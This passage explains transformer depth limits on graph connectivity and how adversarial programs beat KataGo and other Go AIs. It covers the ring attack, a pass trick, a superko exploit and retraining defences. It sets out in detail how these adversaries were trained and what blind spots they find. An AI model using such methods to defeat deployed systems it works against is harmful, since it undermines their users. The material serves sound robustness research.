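The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ therefore still appears to be unproven, although a proof may not be far off, because a modest improvement on a known type of bound would be enough. A threshold circuit of depth d that computes the parity of n bits needs at least about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires, with c about 2.41. In 2019, Chen and Tell proved that TC0 and NC1 differ if a bound of this form holds for one of the hardest problems in NC1, and for every c greater than 1.

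### Depth that grows with the input

Merrill and Sabharwal's positive result doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. They prove that a transformer can decide connectivity in any graph of n vertices (a graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them) if it has

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. Their transformer uses the doubling method. For every three vertices i, k and j, one layer checks whether known routes lead from i to k and from k to j. The next layer checks, for each pair i and j, whether any k worked. The network repeats these two layers, and each repetition doubles the length of route it can detect. Another 17 layers at the start label the input, and a final layer reads off the answer.

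The formula gives 36 layers for the 361 points of a Go board, 32 for 128 vertices, and 80 for more than two billion. The construction also needs n³ blank positions as working space, or about 47 million for a Go board, so it shows that an exact method exists but is not a practical design. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that adding depth is much more efficient than the alternatives. A transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input's length. Letting it write out intermediate steps adds computation, but the transformer still stays within TC0 if the number of steps grows only as log n.

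They then checked whether ordinary training makes use of extra depth. Their test gave a transformer a series of rearrangements of five objects and asked for the combined effect after each one, much like following five cups as somebody shuffles them. This problem is among the hardest in NC1. They trained networks of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded how many rearrangements each could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. Taking the best network at each depth, they found that the number n was related to the number of layers d by approximately

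d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

By this formula, a six-layer network can follow about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer network about 310. Adding five layers roughly doubles the number. Widening a six-layer network from 512 to 1,024 units adds only about seven rearrangements, bringing the total to around 30. So training can find a method that uses depth about as efficiently as the theory predicts. But these results come from the best of several runs, so typical runs may do worse, and the tests used sequences no longer than those in training.

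### What training finds when a shortcut is available

Guessing rarely works for tracking shuffled objects, because every rearrangement affects the answer. For connectivity in random graphs, as in Go, a rough guess is often right. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied which method a transformer learns in that situation.

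They gave two-layer transformers random graphs with 20 vertices, in which each possible link had an 8 percent chance of being present. The input was a table of direct links, like table A above, and the network had to output a table showing which pairs were connected. An output counted as correct only if every pair was right. On new graphs of the same kind, the networks were almost perfect. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, or two separate, fully linked clusters of ten, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Adding layers and searching widely for better training settings did not help.

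To find out why, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer's output is stored next to the earlier ones and not added to them. Suppose each vertex has a list of everything within r steps of it. In one layer, a vertex can find every other vertex whose list overlaps with its own, which may be up to 2r steps away. It can then add everything on that vertex's list, which extends another r steps. The reach triples with every layer, so L layers can handle graphs in which no two connected vertices are more than

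3^L

steps apart. Two layers reach 9 steps and four reach 81, so the winding chain, at 198 steps, needs five.

Ye and colleagues also proved that this is the maximum when no weight is negative, because for any such weights the network gives a wrong answer on some graph with a longest distance of 3^L + 1. If the network ever marks two unconnected vertices as connected, one can build a graph that keeps this mistake and also contains a path of length 3^L + 1. If it never makes such a mistake, information cannot spread faster than threefold per layer, so it fails to mark the ends of such a path as connected. In experiments, trained networks with two and three layers were more than 99 percent accurate up to 9 and 27 steps, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit. These experiments allowed negative weights, so the bound seems to hold somewhat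 more widely than the proof shows.

The two chains that the original networks failed on are only 9 steps long, short enough for two layers to handle. Those networks could have implemented the right method but had learned a different one.

Ye and colleagues traced this to a competition between two parts of the weights. One part passes information only between linked vertices, and so carries out the multiplication of the table. The other uses only each vertex's degree, the number of links it has, and predicts that two vertices are connected if both have high degrees. This is a good guess in a random graph, because well-linked vertices mostly belong to one large cluster. But in a graph of two separate clusters of ten, where every vertex has nine links, it wrongly predicts that all the vertices are connected to each other.

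Early in training, both parts grow because both get the easy pairs right. After that, which part prevails depends on the training graphs. When two vertices are connected by a route longer than the network can trace, the multiplying part doesn't help, so training strengthens the guess based on degrees. When a graph has separate pieces, the guess wrongly connects vertices in different pieces, so training weakens it. The guess remains if long routes are common enough in the training graphs.

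Ye and colleagues therefore removed every training graph with a distance beyond the network's capacity. In a one-layer network, the multiplying part then made up nearly all of the weights. A standard two-layer transformer trained on graphs with distances up to 9 generalised to the two chains, which one trained on unrestricted graphs could not do. The restricted training also improved generalisation to the two clusters.

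Results also depended on whether the training graphs reached the networks' capacity, which is a distance of 3 for one-layer networks. When Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks on distances up to 2, the networks solved two-chain graphs of the matching size but failed on the next size up. Networks trained on distances up to 3 did best, and those trained on distances up to 4 struggled with both sizes. A few training graphs beyond capacity did no harm, and networks still answered perfectly when the multiplying part made up more than about 90 percent of the weights.

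This is strong evidence about cause, because changing only the data changed the method. But it comes from very small graphs, with 8 to 64 vertices, and part of the theory assumes that the weights treat all vertices alike, so applying it to KataGo takes some extrapolation. It suggests that when a chain is too long for a network to trace, training on the right verdict may reward the network for using a statistical clue, such as the number of friendly stones nearby. Adding more hard examples could then strengthen its reliance on that clue.

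Even the repaired network lacks a method for graphs of every size. It is exact within its capacity but fails beyond it, as the ten-step marking procedure fails on the ring of 40 stones. Whether the network has the exact concept depends on the stated domain. It may have the concept for graphs with distances up to 9, but it does not for connected graphs in general.

High accuracy on a grid doesn't settle whether a network has the concept of connectivity either. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grid-shaped graphs but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. Its explanation is that a network can place a grid's vertices in a simple space and infer from their positions whether a path exists. A Go board is also a grid, but any point can be empty, so the coordinates of two stones don't show whether they are connected.

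### Shortcuts and longer inputs

A shortcut can also be a correct method. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studied finite automata, machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of internal states. Simulating an automaton directly takes T steps for T symbols. The paper proves that transformers can often do the same computation with far fewer than T layers, and that for some automata the number of layers needed doesn't depend on T. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned such shortcuts through ordinary training.

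A transformer can compute parity with a shortcut, but it may not learn a version that works for every input. An automaton for parity flips between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. A transformer can instead count all the 1s at once and then decide whether the total is odd, without imitating the automaton's steps. This method is exact in principle, but the network has to learn which totals are odd, and training gives it evidence only about totals that occur. If no total in training exceeds 40, the examples don't determine what the network does with 41, and it may have learned only a table of 41 answers, one for each total from 0 to 40.

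Length generalisation, meaning performance on inputs longer than those in training, is a natural test for the concept of a chain because a chain has no maximum length. *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposes that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program solves the task at every length, using only operations that a transformer performs easily. Parity has a very short program in an ordinary programming language but not in one limited to those operations, and transformers generalise poorly on it. A rule that is simple for a person may therefore not be simple for a network. The instruction to keep marking stones until no more join takes one line in an ordinary language, but it contains a loop with no fixed number of rounds, which a transformer of fixed depth cannot carry out directly. More recent work, such as *Algebraic Decomposition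 Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), applies the algebra of automata to length generalisation.

These results make some outcomes more likely than others, but they don't determine what a particular network has learned. Ye and colleagues trained two standard transformers with the same design and number of layers on random graphs with 20 vertices. Every theorem about what that design can compute applies to both, but a test on two separate chains showed that only one could handle them. For the simplified networks, Ye and colleagues could also use a formula to measure how much of the weights belonged to each method, but nobody has such a formula for KataGo's weights. Theory alone therefore cannot confirm or refute a specific account of KataGo's blunders, such as the suggestion that its network counts the same liberties more than once as information travels around a ring.

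## How strong Go programs misjudge ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues wanted to find out whether a program that plays far better than any human could still lose to a weak opponent trained only to beat it. They were not looking for a problem with rings, and learned of KataGo's weakness with them only after their own program had exploited it.

### Training against a fixed opponent

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights, called the victim. They trained the adversary only on data from its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

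The adversary chooses its moves with a modified tree search. At its own turns in the tree, it uses nearly the same formula as KataGo. At the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network and samples a reply from the output probabilities. An ordinary search would assume that the victim plays like the adversary, which is far from true here. Sampling from the network exactly models a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates the strength of one that searches.

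A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. The adversary could still learn from its losses, because KataGo's design also trains the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point. The team also started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half of its games. They then raised the victim's search in stages, from none to 131,072 visits. The adversary's network had only 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim, and the adversary searched 600 visits per move.

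### The passing trick and its patch

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the areas that KataGo dominated. Human players would agree that the strays were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules that KataGo trained on have no such step, so an area with enemy stones in it gives its owner no points for the empty space. When KataGo passed without capturing the strays, the adversary passed too and won.

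In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move on the board, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and its lead at about 135 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by about 86 points. The adversary's network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly, so a neural network can judge such positions.

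This trick failed completely once KataGo used a little search (32 visits). Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary lost every game against the patched version. The team then trained a second adversary from scratch against patched versions of KataGo, and it learned to attack ring-shaped groups.

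### The ring attack

An expert player on the team analyzed one of the games in detail. KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits, estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary, playing White, began to set up a group in one quarter of the board. Black's stones surrounded the group, which was dead by normal standards because its eye space was a two-by-two square of empty points that White could not turn into two eyes. From move 74, the adversary slowly built a second wall outside Black's stones and led Black to connect those stones into a ring around the dead group.

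Until move 189, KataGo, playing Black, had simple ways to save the ring. The expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might find them, but KataGo played none of them. After that it could not recover, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so both its wins and its losses are large. In the sample games against strong KataGo settings on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary usually won by more than 100 points, and when the attack failed it lost by between 128 and 283.

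| KataGo's settings | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The unpatched results matter because the patch has a flaw. In some positions passing is the best move, and a patched KataGo has to give up stones instead. The ring attack works just as well without the patch, so it doesn't depend on that flaw. The last two rows are less precise than the others. With 50 games, a result of 72 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 83 percent. Still, KataGo lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

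Training the second adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, although an earlier version that had used 7.6 percent already won 94 percent of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. Some critics objected that an attack requiring so much computation is weak evidence about KataGo's skill. But a failure that is hard to find isn't necessarily narrow, and people could reproduce the attack by hand once they had seen it.

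### What more search changes

If KataGo's network misjudges a ring, search can still find a winning move by looking ahead to the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. The team's expert identified the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won. KataGo preferred a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but ranked a winning move first in eight of them with 500,000.

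The adversary adapted to this during training. In wins by the earlier version, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits, the capture came about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, averaged over 25 games. The fully trained version had faced victims with up to 131,072 visits, and in its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the gap was about 8.4 moves. Two more moves multiply the number of continuations a search has to examine. The team also tested five positions from games KataGo had lost with one million visits. Even with a billion visits for a single move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

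### Other programs and human players

The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Since the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to almost anyone with some experience, it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

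Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than any human. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves. The team estimated in an online discussion that a person who won even 3.5 percent of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 players. Wu had manually tested ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. The adversary therefore probably won less often against the other programs because its attack was tuned to KataGo, not because they judge rings better.

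People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and played without computer help. According to *Human games*, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest available on KGS. In the fifteenth game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top human player beat practically anybody.

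Pelrine's method was to build a small group, let the program surround it, surround the program's stones in turn, and make the capture certain before the program defends. According to the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the program meanwhile plays elsewhere instead of fighting for the ring. Its moves are often slightly slack, as is typical of a program that is far ahead, and the attacker can ignore many of them.

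These games rule out the explanation that the adversary had found a particular sequence of moves that KataGo happens to answer badly, because the ring attack works on different parts of the board, with different stones inside the ring, and against different programs. Go programs do have weaknesses tied to particular sequences, such as in a few very complicated openings. The ring attack fails on small boards because the adversary can build its ring only on boards that are at least 12×12.

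### Breaking the ring without changing the fight

The games don't prove that the ring itself causes the error, because the rings also had a surrounded group inside them, an enemy wall outside and a long capturing race, and any of these might have misled the network. To separate these factors, Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo still misjudged positions where Black's stones surrounded a white group and linked back to themselves. It had no trouble when white stones cut the loop at one point without letting the surrounded group out. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the group inside.

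In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum discussion, RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what a network had learned about living and dead groups when nobody had examined its internals. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" But the evidence is more detailed than a win estimate, because KataGo's ownership prediction gives a separate forecast for every group. Wu had made and broken connections, filled in eyes, and added and removed liberties across many positions. The large error appeared when a new connection closed a ring. Surrounding another group did not cause it by itself, and neither did changes to neighbouring groups that left the outcome of the race the same.

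Wang and colleagues built pairs of similar positions to study the network's internal activity, and found a clear difference in a few parts of the 26th layer. In one hand-made pair, swapping the colours of a few stones closes or breaks the ring. The swap doesn't change the score, the fate of any group, any liberty count or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. In a pair based on a real game, changing the colour of one stone has the same effect and changes the score by at most one point.

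These comparisons count against the most obvious alternative explanation, that KataGo misjudges rings because they are long chains and long chains are hard to follow. Breaking the loop leaves a chain of almost the same length, and KataGo judges it correctly. The comparisons are informal, though. Wu describes a consistent pattern but doesn't say how many positions were tested or list any exceptions.

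In some of the adversary's games, however, the ring had one stone missing, and Wang and colleagues think the network treated it as closed anyway. If the network followed only chains in the strict sense, a gap should have had the same effect as a cut. It may instead follow groups, as players do. That would fit cases B and C, where enemy stones have cut the loop.

### Two ways to count liberties

Wu has proposed a specific mechanism, which starts from two definitions of a chain's liberties. The first is the one in the rules:

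liberties = the number of different empty points next to any stone in the chain

The second method adds up counts along the chain. It starts at one stone, counts the empty points next to it, then does the same for each neighbouring stone of the same colour, moving outwards without turning back. When the chain touches an empty point from more than one side, such as the shared point at the corner of an L, it subtracts from the total to correct for counting that point more than once.

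A convolutional network can carry out the second definition easily. Information moves only one point per layer, so Wu compares the process to a game of telephone. Suppose a stone's eastern neighbour has passed on a count of three liberties, and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north. It then passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Counts travel in the other direction in the same way. In symbols, if e(i) is the number of liberties credited to stone i, the count that reaches stone i from one side after t steps, including its own, is

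mₜ(i) = e(i) + mₜ₋₁(i − 1)

where stone i − 1 is the previous stone along the chain, and all counts start at zero.

On a chain without loops, the two definitions agree. For example, if five stones in a line are credited with 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties, the middle stone receives 1 from the left and 1 from the right and adds its own 2, for the correct total of 4. More steps don't change this total, because there are no stones beyond the two ends. The total is also correct when the chain has branches, because each branch's total arrives exactly once.

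A ring has no ends, so the counts keep going round. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of KataGo. It uses a square ring of 24 stones, seven along each side, with three liberties, one at every eighth stone. The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, so it can pass counts along for about 80 steps.

| Steps | Count at the far end of an open chain of 24 | Count from one direction in a ring of 24 |
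|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 3 | 3 |
| 48 | 3 | 6 |
| 80 | 3 | 10 |

After 80 steps, the count has gone round the ring three and a third times and reached 10. The count in the opposite direction has also reached 10, so adding the two at a stone gives about 20 liberties, when the group really has 3. A group with 20 liberties would win nearly any capturing race, so a network that relied on this number would not defend the group.

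The count in this example would be inconsistent with KataGo's input, which labels chains with up to three liberties. With six liberties, the same procedure gives 20 from each direction, which is consistent with the input.

To handle ring-shaped groups correctly, the network would have to record which stones it had already visited. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows links without listing the places it has visited. Such code is shorter, and it works unless the links form a loop. The correct definition is neater as mathematics, but the approximate one is easier to carry out. In a neural network, keeping the record would also use capacity that training could put to other uses.

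Training also gives the network little reason to learn to judge large rings correctly. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. In another forum discussion, *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, adds that many of these rings survive anyway, because eyes that would be false in an ordinary group can be real in a ring, so the wrong procedure still gives the right answer. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

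### How well the mechanism fits

Wu has some further evidence that information about groups travels step by step. According to the discussion with RobertJasiek, Wu trained networks years earlier that had too few layers to carry information across the board. When a large chain had two eyes at one end, the networks' ownership output predicted that the stones near the eyes would survive, but this prediction weakened further along the chain. Under the rules, a chain lives or dies as a whole, so the networks were not treating it as a single object.

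*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group, so miscounted liberties cannot fully explain its mistakes on rings. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring, and that the hypothesis predicts success on them and failure on rings. This answer convincingly shows that the ring matters, but a different procedure that also fails on rings would produce the same pattern.

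Wu thought the account was more than 70 percent likely to be broadly right. This estimate applies to a looser claim than the arithmetic above, that the main causes are the way convolutional networks pass information and the rarity of rings in the training data. The first cause has since lost some support, because *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) found that ring attacks also beat a transformer-based program. A transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, although it may still learn to do so.

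Wu has also advised researchers to look at eyes before liberties, because the same error seems to affect both. An extra lap matters more for eyes. Suppose the ring of 24 stones has one eye and the network passes a count of eyes around it in the same way. After 48 steps the count is two, and in KataGo's training games a group with two or more eyes is almost always alive, whatever surrounds it. Counting the same eye twice is therefore enough to make a group in danger look permanently safe. Overcounting liberties has less predictable effects, because a group without eyes is still dead, however many liberties it has, if every enemy group around it is alive and can slowly close in.

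Eyes would also make the hypothesis easier to check, because a researcher looking inside the network would only need to distinguish between zero eyes, one eye, and two or more. The number of liberties can take many values, and its importance depends on the fight.

### What the failure is a failure of

People who accept these results still disagree about what KataGo lacks. Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. But cyclic shapes may not be the missing concept. A player can count a ring's liberties without noticing that it is a ring, because the ordinary definition of a chain still gives the right answer. KataGo's network also clearly responds to rings, since closing one can reverse its evaluation. If the network lacks anything, it lacks the general rule for chains or for safe groups.

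A second reading is that KataGo has a slightly wrong concept. In the online discussion of Wu's hypothesis, another participant argued that the program had learned a concept very close to liberties, one that gives the same answers almost everywhere in normal play. Under Wu's mechanism, the network would add up counts along chains. It would then use one approximate algorithm for every shape rather than a collection of heuristics, and its errors would have a single cause. This would also explain why separately trained programs fail on the same shapes, which would be a strange coincidence if each had its own set of narrow rules.

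Other shapes cause trouble too. Earlier in its training, before it specialised in rings, the second adversary was already beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties. Wang and colleagues report that most of these groups were not rings. KataGo's decisive mistake was often to fill one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, which let the adversary capture everything. KataGo's input labels chains with two liberties, so an inflated liberty count is unlikely to explain the mistake. Leela Zero can also fail to notice that a large chain is one move from capture, even when there is no ring. Wu took these failures as a sign that networks accumulate rules of thumb that work almost all of the time.

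The adversary's earlier attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because the captures came soon enough for search to find them. The ring attack may stand out partly because its captures come too late for search to find. KataGo's network could have many gaps of similar size, most of which search hides.

The paper gives similar evidence from a hand-made position. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them all. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to join those two immediately. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that this simple plan is difficult because KataGo must follow it for many moves without a mistake. This weakness differs from miscounting around a ring, but it also involves a rule that people easily apply to every case.

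Others attribute these errors only to a shortage of training data. Wu reported that after two months in which a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started from ring positions, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of them. This doesn't settle whether such training teaches the general rule. The shortage explains why the network learned what it did, whether that was a patchwork or a single faulty procedure. It doesn't show that KataGo had the concept of a chain all along, because someone who has that concept can apply it to a ring without having seen one, since the definition already covers rings.

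KataGo may never have needed literal liberty counts. Wu expects the network to track how many moves a capture will really take, which can depend on which enemy group is in the race. If so, its internal numbers could differ from the literal count without being wrong. This cannot explain KataGo's misjudgments of rings, because its predictions changed between edited positions in which the real state of the fight was the same. But it does matter when looking for the concept inside the network, since a researcher who searched only for literal liberty counts could find errors where there are none. Predicting that a ring will survive when the opponent can capture it by force is an error on any definition.

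## Whether training on counterexamples teaches the general case

If KataGo misjudges rings because few appeared in its training, the obvious remedy is to train it on more of them. Testing the retrained network on new kinds of ring also gives evidence about what a network learns from examples. It should judge them correctly if it has learned the general concept, and fail if it has only added corrections for the rings in its training.

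Counting liberties on an empty board is a small example. The rule "twice the number of stones, plus two, minus one for each bend" gives 30 for a square ring of 16 stones, but the right answer is 28. Suppose two learners see this counterexample. The first switches from the rule to marking connected stones until no more join. The second keeps the rule but subtracts two more whenever the chain is a ring. Both now get 28, and both correctly get 76 for the ring of 40 stones, which neither has seen. But a ring of eight stones around a single empty point has 13 liberties, and the second learner's rule gives 12. So a learner that fails on a new variant lacks the exact concept, but one that succeeds on one or two may lack it too.

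Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: adding ring positions to the training games, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and replacing the convolutional network with a transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each finished program. This test is much harder to pass than a replay of the old attack, because a new adversary can look for any remaining gap.

### Ring positions in KataGo's training

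In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written positions based on the ring attack to start 0.08 percent of its self-play games. Go players online then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the developers raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, the original adversary no longer won any games.

New adversaries still won. Wang and colleagues had already trained one against the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues trained it further, first against the December 2023 network and then, in a separate run, against the May 2024 network.

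| KataGo network | Time spent training with ring positions | New adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | New adversary's wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

How often an attack succeeds depends partly on which gap the adversary happens to find. A different adversary attacked each network, so the rising win rates don't show that training on rings made KataGo worse at them. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35 percent of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against the December network itself.

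The December adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had narrowed the range of rings that still worked. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from these games to its training, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent. The win rate also fell faster than the original adversary's had during the first retraining, which took several hundred million training steps.

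The next adversary made the ring bigger and more oblong. Its training took 293 processor-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), starting from an adversary that had already trained for 3,378. Training KataGo had taken about 41,500. The bigger ring was also easier for a person to copy. According to the project's page *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the December attack against KataGo with 512 visits, but needed only three to beat the same network with 4,096 visits using a big ring.

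A player who has learned to defend a ring of one size can defend a larger one without further training. In all of these games, KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing the group inside, which had few liberties and no way to escape.

### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet specialised in rings. The new adversary exploited a different weakness and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. Its training took 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

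The trick depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo has a stone that the adversary can threaten, and it adds a second stone next to it for no good reason. The adversary captures both. KataGo would normally take back the capturing stone, but superko forbids this because it would recreate the position from before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary uses the extra move to complete a second eye and revive a group that should have been dead. In one sample game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It gave away stones in this way at moves 344 and 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

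KataGo had always trained with superko, and its input marks moves that the rule forbids. But the mark comes too late, because taking back the stone becomes illegal only after the adversary has captured the two stones. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, Wu reported that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The shape is fairly common in real games, and it is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. Wu's best guess is that the network learned from these cases that the shape is safe but missed the rare exception.

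The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so a little more search usually avoids it, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. After KataGo's developer added positions from these games to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the May 2024 network. Older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so training on rings probably didn't create the weakness. As in the ring failure, though, the network relied on a regularity in its games and failed to apply a rule it rarely needed.

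### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wrote positions by hand and gave them a small share of the training. Tseng and colleagues gave counterexamples a larger share and generated them automatically. They started from the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. They repeated this nine times.

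KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary. With 256 visits it won more than 95 percent of games but rarely all of them, even though the adversaries were weak players in general. The final network kept most of its ordinary strength. With 4,096 visits, it was rated 107 points below the original, which means it would lose about 65 percent of games between them. But every adversary found a new way to win with a ring. In the second round, the group inside the ring was very large. In rounds four to six it was small, and in rounds seven and eight it contained kos. By round nine, the adversary was building a small diamond, which KataGo surrounded with a square. Tseng and colleagues judged that a person who could beat one of these variants could almost certainly beat them all.

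The ninth adversary, which KataGo had not been trained against, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. This adversary may have had an unusual advantage because it had trained against every earlier version of its opponent. The team therefore trained a new adversary that had never played those versions, using less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the final network. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

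The fresh adversary again relied on a ring, this time one with bamboo joints. In a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The opponent can't normally cut them apart, because if the opponent plays one of the two points, the owner plays the other. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring containing several of these joints, surrounded it, and threatened to cut one of them. KataGo joined the stones, which used up a liberty it needed, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of the adversary's stones, many of which were one move from capture.

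Another new adversary, which started from the original ring attacker, reached a win rate of 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. The ninth adversary's success at 65,536 visits shows that the training hadn't made KataGo safe when it searches deeply, despite these low figures. An adversary's progress is also hard to predict. The original one improved little for several hundred processor-days before it abruptly found an attack that worked against deep search, so an adversary that stops at 4 percent may only have settled on an attack that works against shallow search.

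The defended network wasn't especially hard to attack at 256 visits. After 500 processor-days, the fresh adversary was winning more than 60 percent of games at that setting, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended KataGo. The fresh adversary also didn't depend on searching more than its opponent, since it won 13 percent of games against KataGo with 512 visits while using no search.

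### A transformer trained from scratch

Adding examples may fail if the network's design makes the right rule hard to learn. Every program known to be vulnerable to the ring attack used a convolutional network, or probably did in the case of two closed commercial programs. Wu's explanation, in which liberty counts pass from stone to stone and go round the ring more than once, was also based on how convolutions pass information. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a 16-layer vision transformer, which takes its input in small patches, in this case squares of two by two points. It received the same inputs as KataGo, including the small liberty counts, and learned only from its own games. With heavy search it played at about the level of a top human, and it won two of three games against professionals.

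The original adversary, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. It also beat a small convolutional network trained in the same way as the transformer, so it wasn't exploiting something peculiar to transformers.

One hand-made position on an 11×11 board isolates the effect of the ring. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent, averaged over ten trials. Swapping one stone breaks the ring, and the program's estimate then correctly fell to 1.7 percent. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the original position correctly.

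These results show that a program can misjudge rings without using convolutions. They are evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that blames convolutions, though nobody has checked whether this transformer had learned to pass counts between neighbouring stones anyway. Convolutions may still make the problem somewhat worse, since in the team's comparison the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Both networks became more vulnerable as they got stronger at ordinary Go.

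Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They doubt that a few more layers would help, because the program also lost to its adversary on 13×13 boards, where there is less distance to cover. Theory also suggests that more layers are unnecessary, since five are enough for a simplified transformer to follow a chain of 198 steps. Depth may still matter in practice if the trained network uses its layers inefficiently or needs most of them for other parts of the game.

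They think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore rings and may learn a way of evaluating groups that fails on them. This explanation is hard to separate from a shortage of examples, because self-play also produces the examples.

### Mixing convolutions and attention

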